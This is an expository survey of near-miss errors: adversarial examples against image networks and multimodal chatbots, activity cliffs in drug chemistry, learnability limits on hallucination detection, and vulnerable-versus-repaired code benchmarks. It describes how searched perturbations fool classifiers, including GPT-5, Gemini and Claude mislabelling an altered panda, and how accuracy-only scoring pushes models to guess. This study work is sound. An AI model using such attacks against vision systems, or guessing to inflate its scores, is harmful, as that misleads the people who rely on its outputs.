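The search succeeded for every image and network tested. It found changes that made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich". These changes averaged 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

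Szegedy and colleagues presented this as a failure of the smoothness assumption, though the network's answers violate the assumption and the true labels of the pictures do not.

Random changes do much less harm. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51 percent right. Changes found by searching reduced accuracy to zero, though they were only about one-sixteenth as large.

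A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, shows why the direction of a change matters. Suppose the image has $n$ pixels and all the weights have the same size $w$. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction moves the total by $n\varepsilon w$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the deliberate change therefore typically moves the total 28 times as far as the random one. The total meets the Lipschitz condition, but its constant grows with the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that people often blamed deep networks for this weakness even though linear classifiers share it.

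The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused a 20 percent error rate in another with 100 units per layer. Larger random noise caused no errors. Different networks therefore partly share whatever the search exploits.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation for this. They argued that image collections contain patterns that really do predict the label but that people cannot see and tiny changes can reverse. In their definition, a feature is any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y\,\phi(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst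 permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not.

To test the idea, they gave each training picture a random new label and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "deer".

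| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The 43.7 percent in the last row is the most surprising result, because a network that had learned from visible shapes would call every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network's accuracy must come from patterns in the alterations that also occur in normal pictures.

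On this account, the continuity assumption fails because people and networks measure similarity differently. Two pictures that look identical to us can differ greatly in the patterns the network has learned. Separately trained networks learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why several of them misclassify the same altered picture.

Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and there is now good evidence that some alterations work by exploiting bugs in a particular network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights. An alteration that also changed the copies' answers probably used a pattern in the data. If it fooled only the original network, they attributed it to a bug in that network. Many of the smallest successful alterations exploited bugs,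 while larger ones mostly used predictive patterns. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the picture restored the correct answer about 86 percent of the time for alterations designed to fool only one network, compared with under 5 percent for ordinary adversarial examples.

### How robust networks are now

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, a program searches for the most harmful change within a fixed limit, and the network learns to give the changed picture its original label. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way, the newest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is a change of 8/255 in each colour value, the most robust network was right on 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 75.3 percent of pictures under attack. The best ordinary network gets 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures right, but ordinary networks'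 accuracy can fall to zero under attack. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the robust networks averaged 47 percent under attack, even with a limit half as large. Across four benchmarks, their average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a related design.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason why progress is hard. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of any one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the images a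 network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog has one close by. Across 18 networks, those with fewer dimensions tended to be more robust, but even the most robust had about 250. This correlation does not prove that reducing the dimensions would solve the problem.

A network can be robust to tiny changes and still not draw the boundary between categories where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures that two robust networks labelled differently, one answering "lion", for instance, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with them about half the time, but the average had to be one half, because exactly one network in each pair must match the person's choice.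 A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67 percent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81 percent.

Chatbots that accept images have the same weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are individual demonstrations, so we cannot estimate from them how often such attacks work.

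### Small changes that alter what a picture shows

The second mistake can occur only when a small change alters the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. Networks trained to ignore small changes may still answer "3".

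To make such pictures, they found the closest training digit of a different class for each of 100 test digits, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then copied over only part of the difference between the two. Forty people judged the results. For 55 of the 100 pictures, at least 70 percent of the judges agreed on a new label. The successful pictures typically differed from the originals in about 25 pixels.

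The researchers then tested six networks, all 99 percent accurate on unaltered digits. On the pictures whose label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with the human judges 80 percent of the time. The five networks built to resist small changes agreed only 27 to 58 percent of the time.

Even a network with a mathematical guarantee gave wrong answers. A proof showed that, for at least 87 percent of test digits, the network's answer was correct and no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter it. One of the researchers edited digits by hand within that limit, and the network's answers matched those of human judges on only 12 percent of them. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even when an edit changes the true label.

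The formula for adversarial training shows how this happens. Training tries to minimize the robust error,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\right],$$

where the term in braces counts as 1 if the network's answer differs from $y$ and as 0 otherwise. The label $y$ belongs to the original picture and stays fixed while the picture changes. If a change smaller than $\varepsilon$ turns a 3 into a 5, the formula counts the correct answer, "5", as an error. A larger $\varepsilon$ covers more of these cases. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

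Standard test scores do not reveal the problem because the test digits include few near misses. The digits are centred and tidy, so the classes are well separated and crude features work. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and small changes barely affect it, but it would work poorly on handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the training digits made such shortcuts less useful and improved agreement with people. Networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

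Tramèr and colleagues chose digits, a simple case, because they were the only images for which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 8/255. But they also cite attempts to make CIFAR-10 networks robust to changes of 32/255, which is enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

### Activity cliffs

In chemistry, near misses arise without anyone designing them. Chemists who look for new drugs rely on the principle that similar molecules have similar properties, which is the continuity assumption applied to molecules. An activity cliff is an exception: two molecules with nearly the same structure but very different potency against the same protein. Replacing a single atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of 10, 100 or even 1,000, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based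 approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*

The usual similarity measure starts with a fingerprint, a string of bits that records which small groups of atoms a molecule contains. A common version looks at every atom together with its surroundings up to two bonds away and stores the result in 1,024 bits. For two molecules with fingerprints $A$ and $B$, the Tanimoto similarity is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of bits that are 1 in both}}{\text{number of bits that are 1 in at least one}}.$$

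If each fingerprint has 50 ones and they share 48, the similarity is 48/52, or 0.92.

Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) built the standard benchmark, MoleculeACE, in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*. They collected potency measurements for 30 target proteins and counted two molecules as a cliff if they were at least 90 percent similar and differed in potency more than tenfold. A pair could meet the similarity threshold on any one of three measures: the whole fingerprint, the fingerprint of the molecule's core, or the number of character edits between the molecules' written formulas. A software bug mislabelled some pairs, so the figures here are from their published *Correction* (2023), which left the conclusions unchanged. The benchmark has 48,714 entries, and the share of molecules in at least one cliff ranges from 9 to 54 percent, depending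 on the protein.

The researchers trained 24 methods on 80 percent of the molecules for each protein and tested them on the rest. Typical errors on cliff molecules ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 log units, depending on the method and protein. One log unit is a factor of ten, so these predictions were wrong by a factor of roughly 4 to 55. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on fingerprints, which relies directly on how close the molecules' fingerprints are, performed best on average. It beat neural networks that learned their own representations from molecular structures, perhaps because most of the datasets had only a few hundred to a few thousand molecules.

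For that best method, the error on cliff molecules averaged only 0.08 log units higher than the error on all molecules, though the gap was 0.32 for one protein. These averages understate the difficulty because the group of all molecules includes the cliff molecules. The benchmark also scores each molecule separately. *GraphCliff* (2025) explains that the benchmark records whether a molecule belongs to any cliff but does not list the pairs, so the score does not directly measure whether a method can tell which of two similar molecules is more potent.

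*Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025) presents CheMeleon, a newer network that first learns to predict standard chemical descriptors and then trains on potency data. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) tested CheMeleon and a combination of its representations with TabPFN, a general model for data in tables. Both had strong results overall but still tended to make larger errors on cliff molecules than on others.

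Giving difficult molecules more weight in training may help. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each training molecule by how much its value differed from its closest neighbours' values, and penalized errors on high-scoring molecules more heavily. For lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water), this reduced the gap between the hardest and easiest molecules by up to 30 percent. They also report errors at least 15 percent higher in the most cliff-heavy parts of QM9, a collection of small molecules with calculated properties. However, their QM9 "cliffs" have an average Tanimoto similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.11, so we can infer little from this second result about nearly identical molecules.

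### Why one radius cannot suit every input

Adversarial training and the cliff benchmark both define "close enough" by a fixed radius (8/255 per colour value for adversarial training, 90 percent similarity for the benchmark). For any input $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. A radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ makes a network ignore a change near $x$ that alters the true label. A radius that is safe for every input must be smaller than the lowest $\varepsilon^*(x)$ of any input, and it then doesn't protect the network against larger harmless changes to other inputs.

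Varying the radius from input to input is not enough either. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. They then added random noise that changed the original by the same total amount, and it looked the same as before. Any radius around the goldfinch that includes the noisy copy also includes the pineapple. A better distance would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to this one than any picture of something else. They prove that constructing such a distance for every class is as hard as classifying the pictures correctly.

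Chemists measure the steepness of a cliff with the Structure–Activity Landscape Index, which divides the difference in potency by the distance between the molecules:

$$\text{SALI} = \frac{|\text{potency}_1 - \text{potency}_2|}{1 - s}.$$

An index of activity cliffs divides the difference in activity between two molecules by one minus their similarity. The result is the smallest constant $K$ that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for that pair. At a similarity of 0.92, two molecules whose activities differ by 0.1 log units have an index of 1.25, while two whose activities differ by 3 log units, or a thousandfold, have an index of 37.5. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) warns that inconsistent use of this correction has led to inflated claims about how well models predict cliffs.

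As with sentences, the right radius depends on the question. The fingerprint similarity of two molecules doesn't depend on which protein a chemist is studying, but the molecules may be equally potent against one protein and differ a thousandfold in potency against another.

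## Learning what is correct from correct examples alone

Image classifiers train on pictures of every class, and a network learning parity trains on both even and odd strings. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, most of which people wrote believing it was correct. This text contains many right answers but few wrong ones labelled as wrong. For example, textbooks often print $(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 2x + 1$, but they rarely print the wrong versions with the label "incorrect".

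Suppose a learner must choose between a narrow rule that accepts only true equations and a broad rule that also accepts the near miss $(x+1)^2 = x^2 - 2x + 1$. Every true equation fits both rules, so no number of them can refute the broad one. With only two rules, the learner can assume the narrow one until it sees an example that the narrow rule rejects. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no such strategy works for some very simple collections of rules.

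### Gold's argument

Gold described learning as a game. A teacher secretly picks a set from a collection of sets that the learner knows, and names its members one at a time. The teacher chooses the order and may repeat members, but must eventually name each one. After every example the learner guesses which set it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It has unlimited time and memory, and it doesn't need to know when it has reached that point.

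Let the collection contain every finite set of positive whole numbers, such as {1} or {2, 5, 9}, and one infinite set, the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set. The teacher starts by naming 1 over and over. If this went on forever it would be a proper presentation of {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}. The teacher then switches to 2, and continues in the same way:

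| The teacher repeats | Numbers named so far | The learner must eventually guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | {1} |
| 2 | 1, 2 | {1, 2} |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| and so on | | |

The teacher eventually names each positive whole number, so the full sequence is a proper presentation of the infinite set. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that set. Any learner that succeeds on all the finite sets therefore fails on the infinite one.

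Without the infinite set, the problem is easy, since the learner can always guess exactly the numbers it has heard. A learner could instead guess the infinite set after hearing, say, a hundred different numbers. If the true set has exactly a hundred members, that guess is wrong, and no later example will contradict it.

### When correct examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that separates the possible cases from the impossible ones. Each set $L$ in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set $T$ of its members such that no other set in the collection contains $T$ and lies entirely within $L$. Once the teacher has named everything in $T$, the learner can safely guess $L$. If the true set is different, it must have a member outside $L$, and the guess will fail when the teacher names that member.

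The sets of multiples (all multiples of 1, all multiples of 2, and so on) meet this condition. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any set of multiples that contains 6 contains all the multiples of 6. A learner can guess the multiples of the largest number that divides everything it has heard. After 12 and 18 it guesses the multiples of 6, and if 10 comes next it guesses the multiples of 2. Each change makes the divisor smaller, so the guess eventually stops changing.

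In Gold's collection, each finite set can serve as its own tell-tale, but the infinite set has none, because every finite subset of it is a smaller set in the collection.

*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the tell-tales must be available to the learner, not merely exist. It also points out that the collection of all regular languages fails the condition. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The strings with an even number of ones are one example, because the machine only has to remember whether the count so far is even. Every finite set of strings is also regular, so Gold's argument applies. A learner that succeeds on every finite set of strings cannot always settle on the language of strings with an even number of ones when it sees only strings from that language.

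Resemblance to correct examples is therefore enough only if the learner's inductive bias has already excluded most of the possible rules. One example can exclude every rule narrower than the correct one when the only candidates are sets of multiples, but no finite number of examples can do this for the even strings when every regular language is a candidate.

### Detecting falsehoods is as hard as identifying the truth

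Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied these results to hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a language model produces. In their setting, each language in a collection stands for a possible world and contains the statements that are true there. The language of the actual world is $K$, and the statements a model can produce form a set $G$. A detector receives statements from $K$ one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in $G$. It must decide whether $G$ contains anything outside $K$, and it succeeds if its answer is eventually right and stays right.

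A detector can provably succeed for exactly those collections in which a learner can identify $K$ from true statements. Such identification requires Angluin's condition, which very few collections meet, so detection from correct examples alone is usually impossible.

One half of the proof turns a successful learner, whose guess eventually equals $K$, into a detector. The detector works through a list of all possible statements, checking one more at each step, and reports a falsehood if it finds a statement that is in $G$ but not in the learner's current guess. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood is on the list, so the detector will eventually reach it.

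The other half turns a detector into a learner. It shows that detection is so hard because a working detector must rule out overly broad languages, which correct examples alone can never do. At step $t$ the learner takes the first $t$ languages in the collection and discards any that lack a statement it has seen. It then gives each remaining language to the detector as though it were a model's output, and guesses the earliest one that the detector passes. A language that lacks some true statement drops out when that statement appears. No example rules out a language that contains all of $K$ plus some falsehoods, but the detector eventually rejects it. Only finitely many languages come before $K$, so the learner settles on $K$.

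Karbasi and colleagues wrongly give the sets of multiples as a case where detection is impossible. Those sets have tell-tales, so a detector exists by the paper's own theorem, which the mistake does not affect.

The idealized setting is easier than practice. The training text contains no errors, every statement is either true or false, and the detector has unlimited computing power. The detector can also check whether a statement belongs to any candidate language, which no program could do if the statements were about which programs eventually stop. Karbasi and colleagues argue that an impossibility result in this setting strongly suggests that detection is at least as hard in practice.

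In other ways the setting is much more demanding than practice. The detector must succeed in every possible world and for every order of examples, while a useful detector only needs to be right most of the time in one world. A model also counts as failing if even one of its infinitely many outputs is false. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier task, where the detector only has to notice when the density of falsehoods exceeds some threshold.

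Success "in the limit" can also be of little use. If a model could produce only finitely many statements, a detector could label the model faulty until all of those statements had appeared among the true examples, and correct from then on. This would work for every collection, but the detector would treat each true statement as false until it appeared among the examples.

### What labelled errors add

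Labelled wrong examples remove the obstacle in Gold's game. Suppose the teacher goes through all the positive whole numbers and says whether each one belongs to the set. The learner guesses the infinite set until the teacher labels some number "not a member". That one label rules out the infinite set, so from then on the learner guesses exactly the members it has heard so far. This strategy succeeds on every set in the collection.

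Karbasi and colleagues proved that with labelled examples, a detector exists for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector flags the model if it can produce any statement labelled "false" so far. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear among the examples with that label.

This detector only keeps a growing list of known falsehoods, so it learns nothing about near misses it has not seen. The theorem therefore shows that labelled errors make detection possible in principle, but not that a practical number of them is enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. As practical evidence, they cite Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who used sentences labelled true or false to train a classifier on a language model's internal states.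 The classifier performed much better than methods based on the probabilities the model gave to sentences.

People can supply labelled errors, or researchers can insert mistakes into correct work, as some do to train proof graders. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes a way to get labelled errors without a labeller. The learner starts with a rule that accepts everything correct and so much else that a few random samples of what it accepts will almost certainly all be wrong. The learner treats these samples as labelled errors, finds a new rule that rejects them and accepts the correct examples, and then samples from what both rules accept. Each round removes more falsehoods. The method relies on falsehoods vastly outnumbering truths among the samples, so it is better suited to narrowing a very broad rule than to removing the last few near misses.

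### Producing correct statements without recognising them all

A learner can produce correct statements without knowing exactly which statements are correct. If it is given 12 as an example and knows that the correct answers are the multiples of some unknown number, it can safely answer 24, 36 and 48, because these are correct whether that number is 12, 6 or 2. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every countable collection of infinite languages, some algorithm eventually produces only new, correct strings.

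The cautious learner lacks breadth, because it leaves out some correct answers. If the set is the multiples of 2, it never says 14. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites later proofs that, for many collections, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. Pretraining pushes models towards breadth, because it penalizes them for giving low probability to text that people write.

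### From generating to judging

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, quantify the resulting errors by showing how any language model can be used to classify strings as valid or erroneous. They divide all plausible strings into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains only valid strings, and the model assigns each string $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its generative error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in $\mathcal{E}$.

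The judge must answer the question "Is this output valid?" Half of its test strings come from $p$, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. It accepts a string if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test strings it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

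$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The fraction is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings the judge accepts and the share of training text those strings make up.

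The proof has a separate case for each of the judge's two kinds of mistake. One kind is false acceptance, where the judge accepts a wrong object. Each wrong object makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, and the judge accepts it only if the model produces it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. False acceptances therefore add at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

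The other mistake is rejecting valid strings. Suppose the rejected valid strings make up a share $q$ of the training text, and hence $q/2$ of the test. The model gives all rejected strings together a probability of at least $q - \delta$. Valid strings account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest, at least $q - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, must belong to errors. Adding this to the part from the first mistake gives the bound.

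### A case with 100 birthdays

Suppose the plausible strings are statements that one of 100 people was born on one of 365 dates. Of these 36,500 statements, 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.003. Each person is equally likely to be mentioned in training text, but the sample the model learned from happens to leave out 20 of them.

A calibrated model gives each of the 80 known birthdays a probability of 1/100. It also gives each of the other 20 people a total probability of 1/100, spread evenly over all 365 dates. Each possible statement about their birthdays therefore has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the judge's threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects all of them, including the 20 true ones, which make up 10 percent of the test. A cautious model repeats only the 80 birthdays it knows.

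| | Calibrated model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | 10% | 10% |
| Miscalibration, $\delta$ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on generative errors | 19.7% | none (below zero) |
| Actual generative errors | 19.9% | 0 |

The cautious model makes no errors, but it is a poor predictor of text. It gives zero probability to the birthdays of 20 people who appear in text, so the standard pretraining loss, $-\log \hat p(x)$, is infinite on strings that state those birthdays. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted strings up or down reduces the expected loss. Pretraining therefore tends to make $\delta$ small.

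In practice nobody knows how many facts are missing from the training data, but the facts that appear exactly once provide an estimate. Alan Turing showed that the share of examples seen only once approximates the chance that the next example will be new. For a new person, training has revealed nothing about the birthday, so we can imagine choosing the date after training has finished. On such facts the judge is right only half the time on average. If $s$ is the share of one-off facts among $N$ training examples, then for birthdays, with at least 99 percent probability,

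$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of them wrong. The guaranteed minimum is somewhat lower. With $\delta = 0$, it is 18 percent for 100 million examples and under 8 percent for a million.

Judges fail when there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, but also when a model is unsuited to its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of", so it cannot distinguish the two sentences and gets at least half the completions wrong.

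The bound can be far too low for near misses. Suppose 1 percent of all plausible errors are near misses, and the judge accepts every one of them while getting everything else right. Then $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is only 0.5 percent, and the lower bound on the model's error rate is at most 1 percent. The model may produce near misses much more often than that, because uniformly random errors are a poor guide to the errors a model tends to make.

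### Objections and replies

The theorem most directly supports a claim about pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. The theorem implies that such a program must be badly calibrated, which is an acceptable drawback in a finished product.

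A post on the forum LessWrong, *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, raised several doubts about the paper based on its abstract and introduction. The post's author suspected that the reduction was trivial, since any model becomes a classifier once we set a threshold on its probabilities. The reduction does work this way, and the proof is short. The hard part of any application is showing that $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is large, which Kalai and colleagues do for arbitrary facts and a few simple models.

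The post also doubted that random facts are the main cause of hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles usually get several mentions and so few of them should be one-off facts. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. Invented references are compatible with the bound for one-off facts, but the bound does not explain them.

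Other researchers have examined the theory's assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) studies an earlier bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The basic bound guarantees nothing once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to remove the dependence on corpus size. *Innovation* derives new lower bounds that complement theirs. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a separate explanation based on limited memory.

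### Why wrong guesses survive later training

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If the test instead deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess had more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

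The LessWrong post also questions this account. Leading models now hallucinate less, even though their test scores have risen, and human or automated graders may reward falsehoods because they fail to spot them. When the post's author asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, a question from the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they did not know. A DeepSeek model made up a date three times in a row, but said it did not know once the question offered that option.

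The *Nature* version includes an experiment on these incentives. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of questions and right answers from 71 to 61 percent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the model higher without the check, even though it made about three times as many errors.

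When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and adapted the check to it, the check improved all four models' scores, whether or not errors were penalized. Stating the rule did not eliminate overconfidence. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, every model scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

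## Vulnerable code and its repaired version

Software security has plenty of the labelled errors that Gold's learner lacked. When developers fix a security flaw, their records include the program before and after the fix. The two versions often differ by only a few lines, which makes the older one a near miss labelled "vulnerable".

### A pair that differs by one line

This function, written in the language C, copies a name into an array with room for 16 characters:

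```c
void save_name(char *input, unsigned length) {
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, input, length);
    store(name, length);
}
```

The `memcpy` command copies `length` characters without checking whether they fit. If someone sends a name of 100 characters, the last 84 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the array in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control of the program. One extra line before `memcpy` repairs the flaw:

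```c
    if (length > 16) return;
```

The vulnerable function has 34 tokens (words, numbers and symbols). The repair adds eight more, so 81 percent of the repaired function is the original code. If the function were ten times as long, the same repair would leave about 98 percent unchanged. If the developer typed `<` instead of `>` in the new line, the function would reject short names and still copy long ones, although 41 of its 42 tokens would match the correct repair.

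Real repairs to vulnerable code are often small. In *Distinguishing Look-Alike Innocent and Vulnerable Code by Subtle Semantic Representation Learning*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe one in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, where a condition failed to check the length of an address. They found that developers had repaired 52.6 percent of a collection of 10,900 vulnerable functions by changing at most five lines. Four neural-network detectors wrongly flagged between 43.5 and 63.1 percent of the repaired functions as vulnerable.

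Learned representations also place the two versions close together. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) used CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to compare vulnerable functions with their repairs, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 out of 1. For one repair to a version check, a model's representations gave a similarity of 0.96. Comparing the syntax trees, which show how the parts of the code fit together, gave 0.91 around the change but only 0.20 for the whole function. These scores differ on how similar the versions are, and none indicates which version is safe.

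Tools that search for copies of known vulnerable code have the same difficulty, because they raise false alarms on repaired copies. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) proposes searching a function's past changes for the repair and dismissing the alarm if it is found.

### The paired test in PrimeVul

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard paired test. Its dataset, PrimeVul, contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others. It includes 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version that share at least 80 percent of their text. A model judges each function separately and gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. A model that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

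Earlier collections had made detectors look much better than they were. Many of these collections labelled every function changed in a security repair as vulnerable, even if the developers had only adjusted it to fit the repair. In four collections with automatic labels, only 25 to 60 percent of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. Some collections also had copies of the same function in both the training and test data, and these copies made up as much as 18.9 percent of the test examples in one collection. Ding and colleagues removed the duplicates, used stricter labelling rules and tested models only on code newer than their training data.

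StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68 percent on an older collection of functions. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. On PrimeVul the same model scored 3 percent, and training it on PrimeVul raised this only to 18 percent. After that training its accuracy was 97.0 percent, slightly below the 97.3 percent it would have had by labeling every function safe. When tested on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, it labeled both correctly in 2.3 percent of pairs and labeled both safe in 88.3 percent.

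GPT-4 got 12.9 percent of pairs right when it wrote out its reasoning, while random guessing got 22.7 percent. Training on contrasts between vulnerable and safe functions raised a smaller model's score only from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. *PatchCon* (2026) makes such training harder by contrasting each vulnerable function with its own repaired version and giving those pairs extra weight.

### What newer models do with pairs

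In 2026, models that read one function at a time still scored low on pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models available online, including reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On a sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs, the models got between 7 and 18 percent right. Stronger models have appeared since then.

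A score below 25 percent does not mean that a model is worse than a coin toss at telling the functions apart. Suppose a model ignores the code and flags each function at random with probability $p$. Its four possible results for a pair have these probabilities:

$$\text{both flagged: } p^2, \qquad \text{both cleared: } (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{right: } p(1-p), \qquad \text{reversed: } p(1-p).$$

A model is "reversed" when it calls the vulnerable version safe and the repaired one vulnerable. A random model is right as often as it is reversed, whatever the value of $p$. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed answers from the share of right ones to see whether a model's answers depend on the difference between the two functions.

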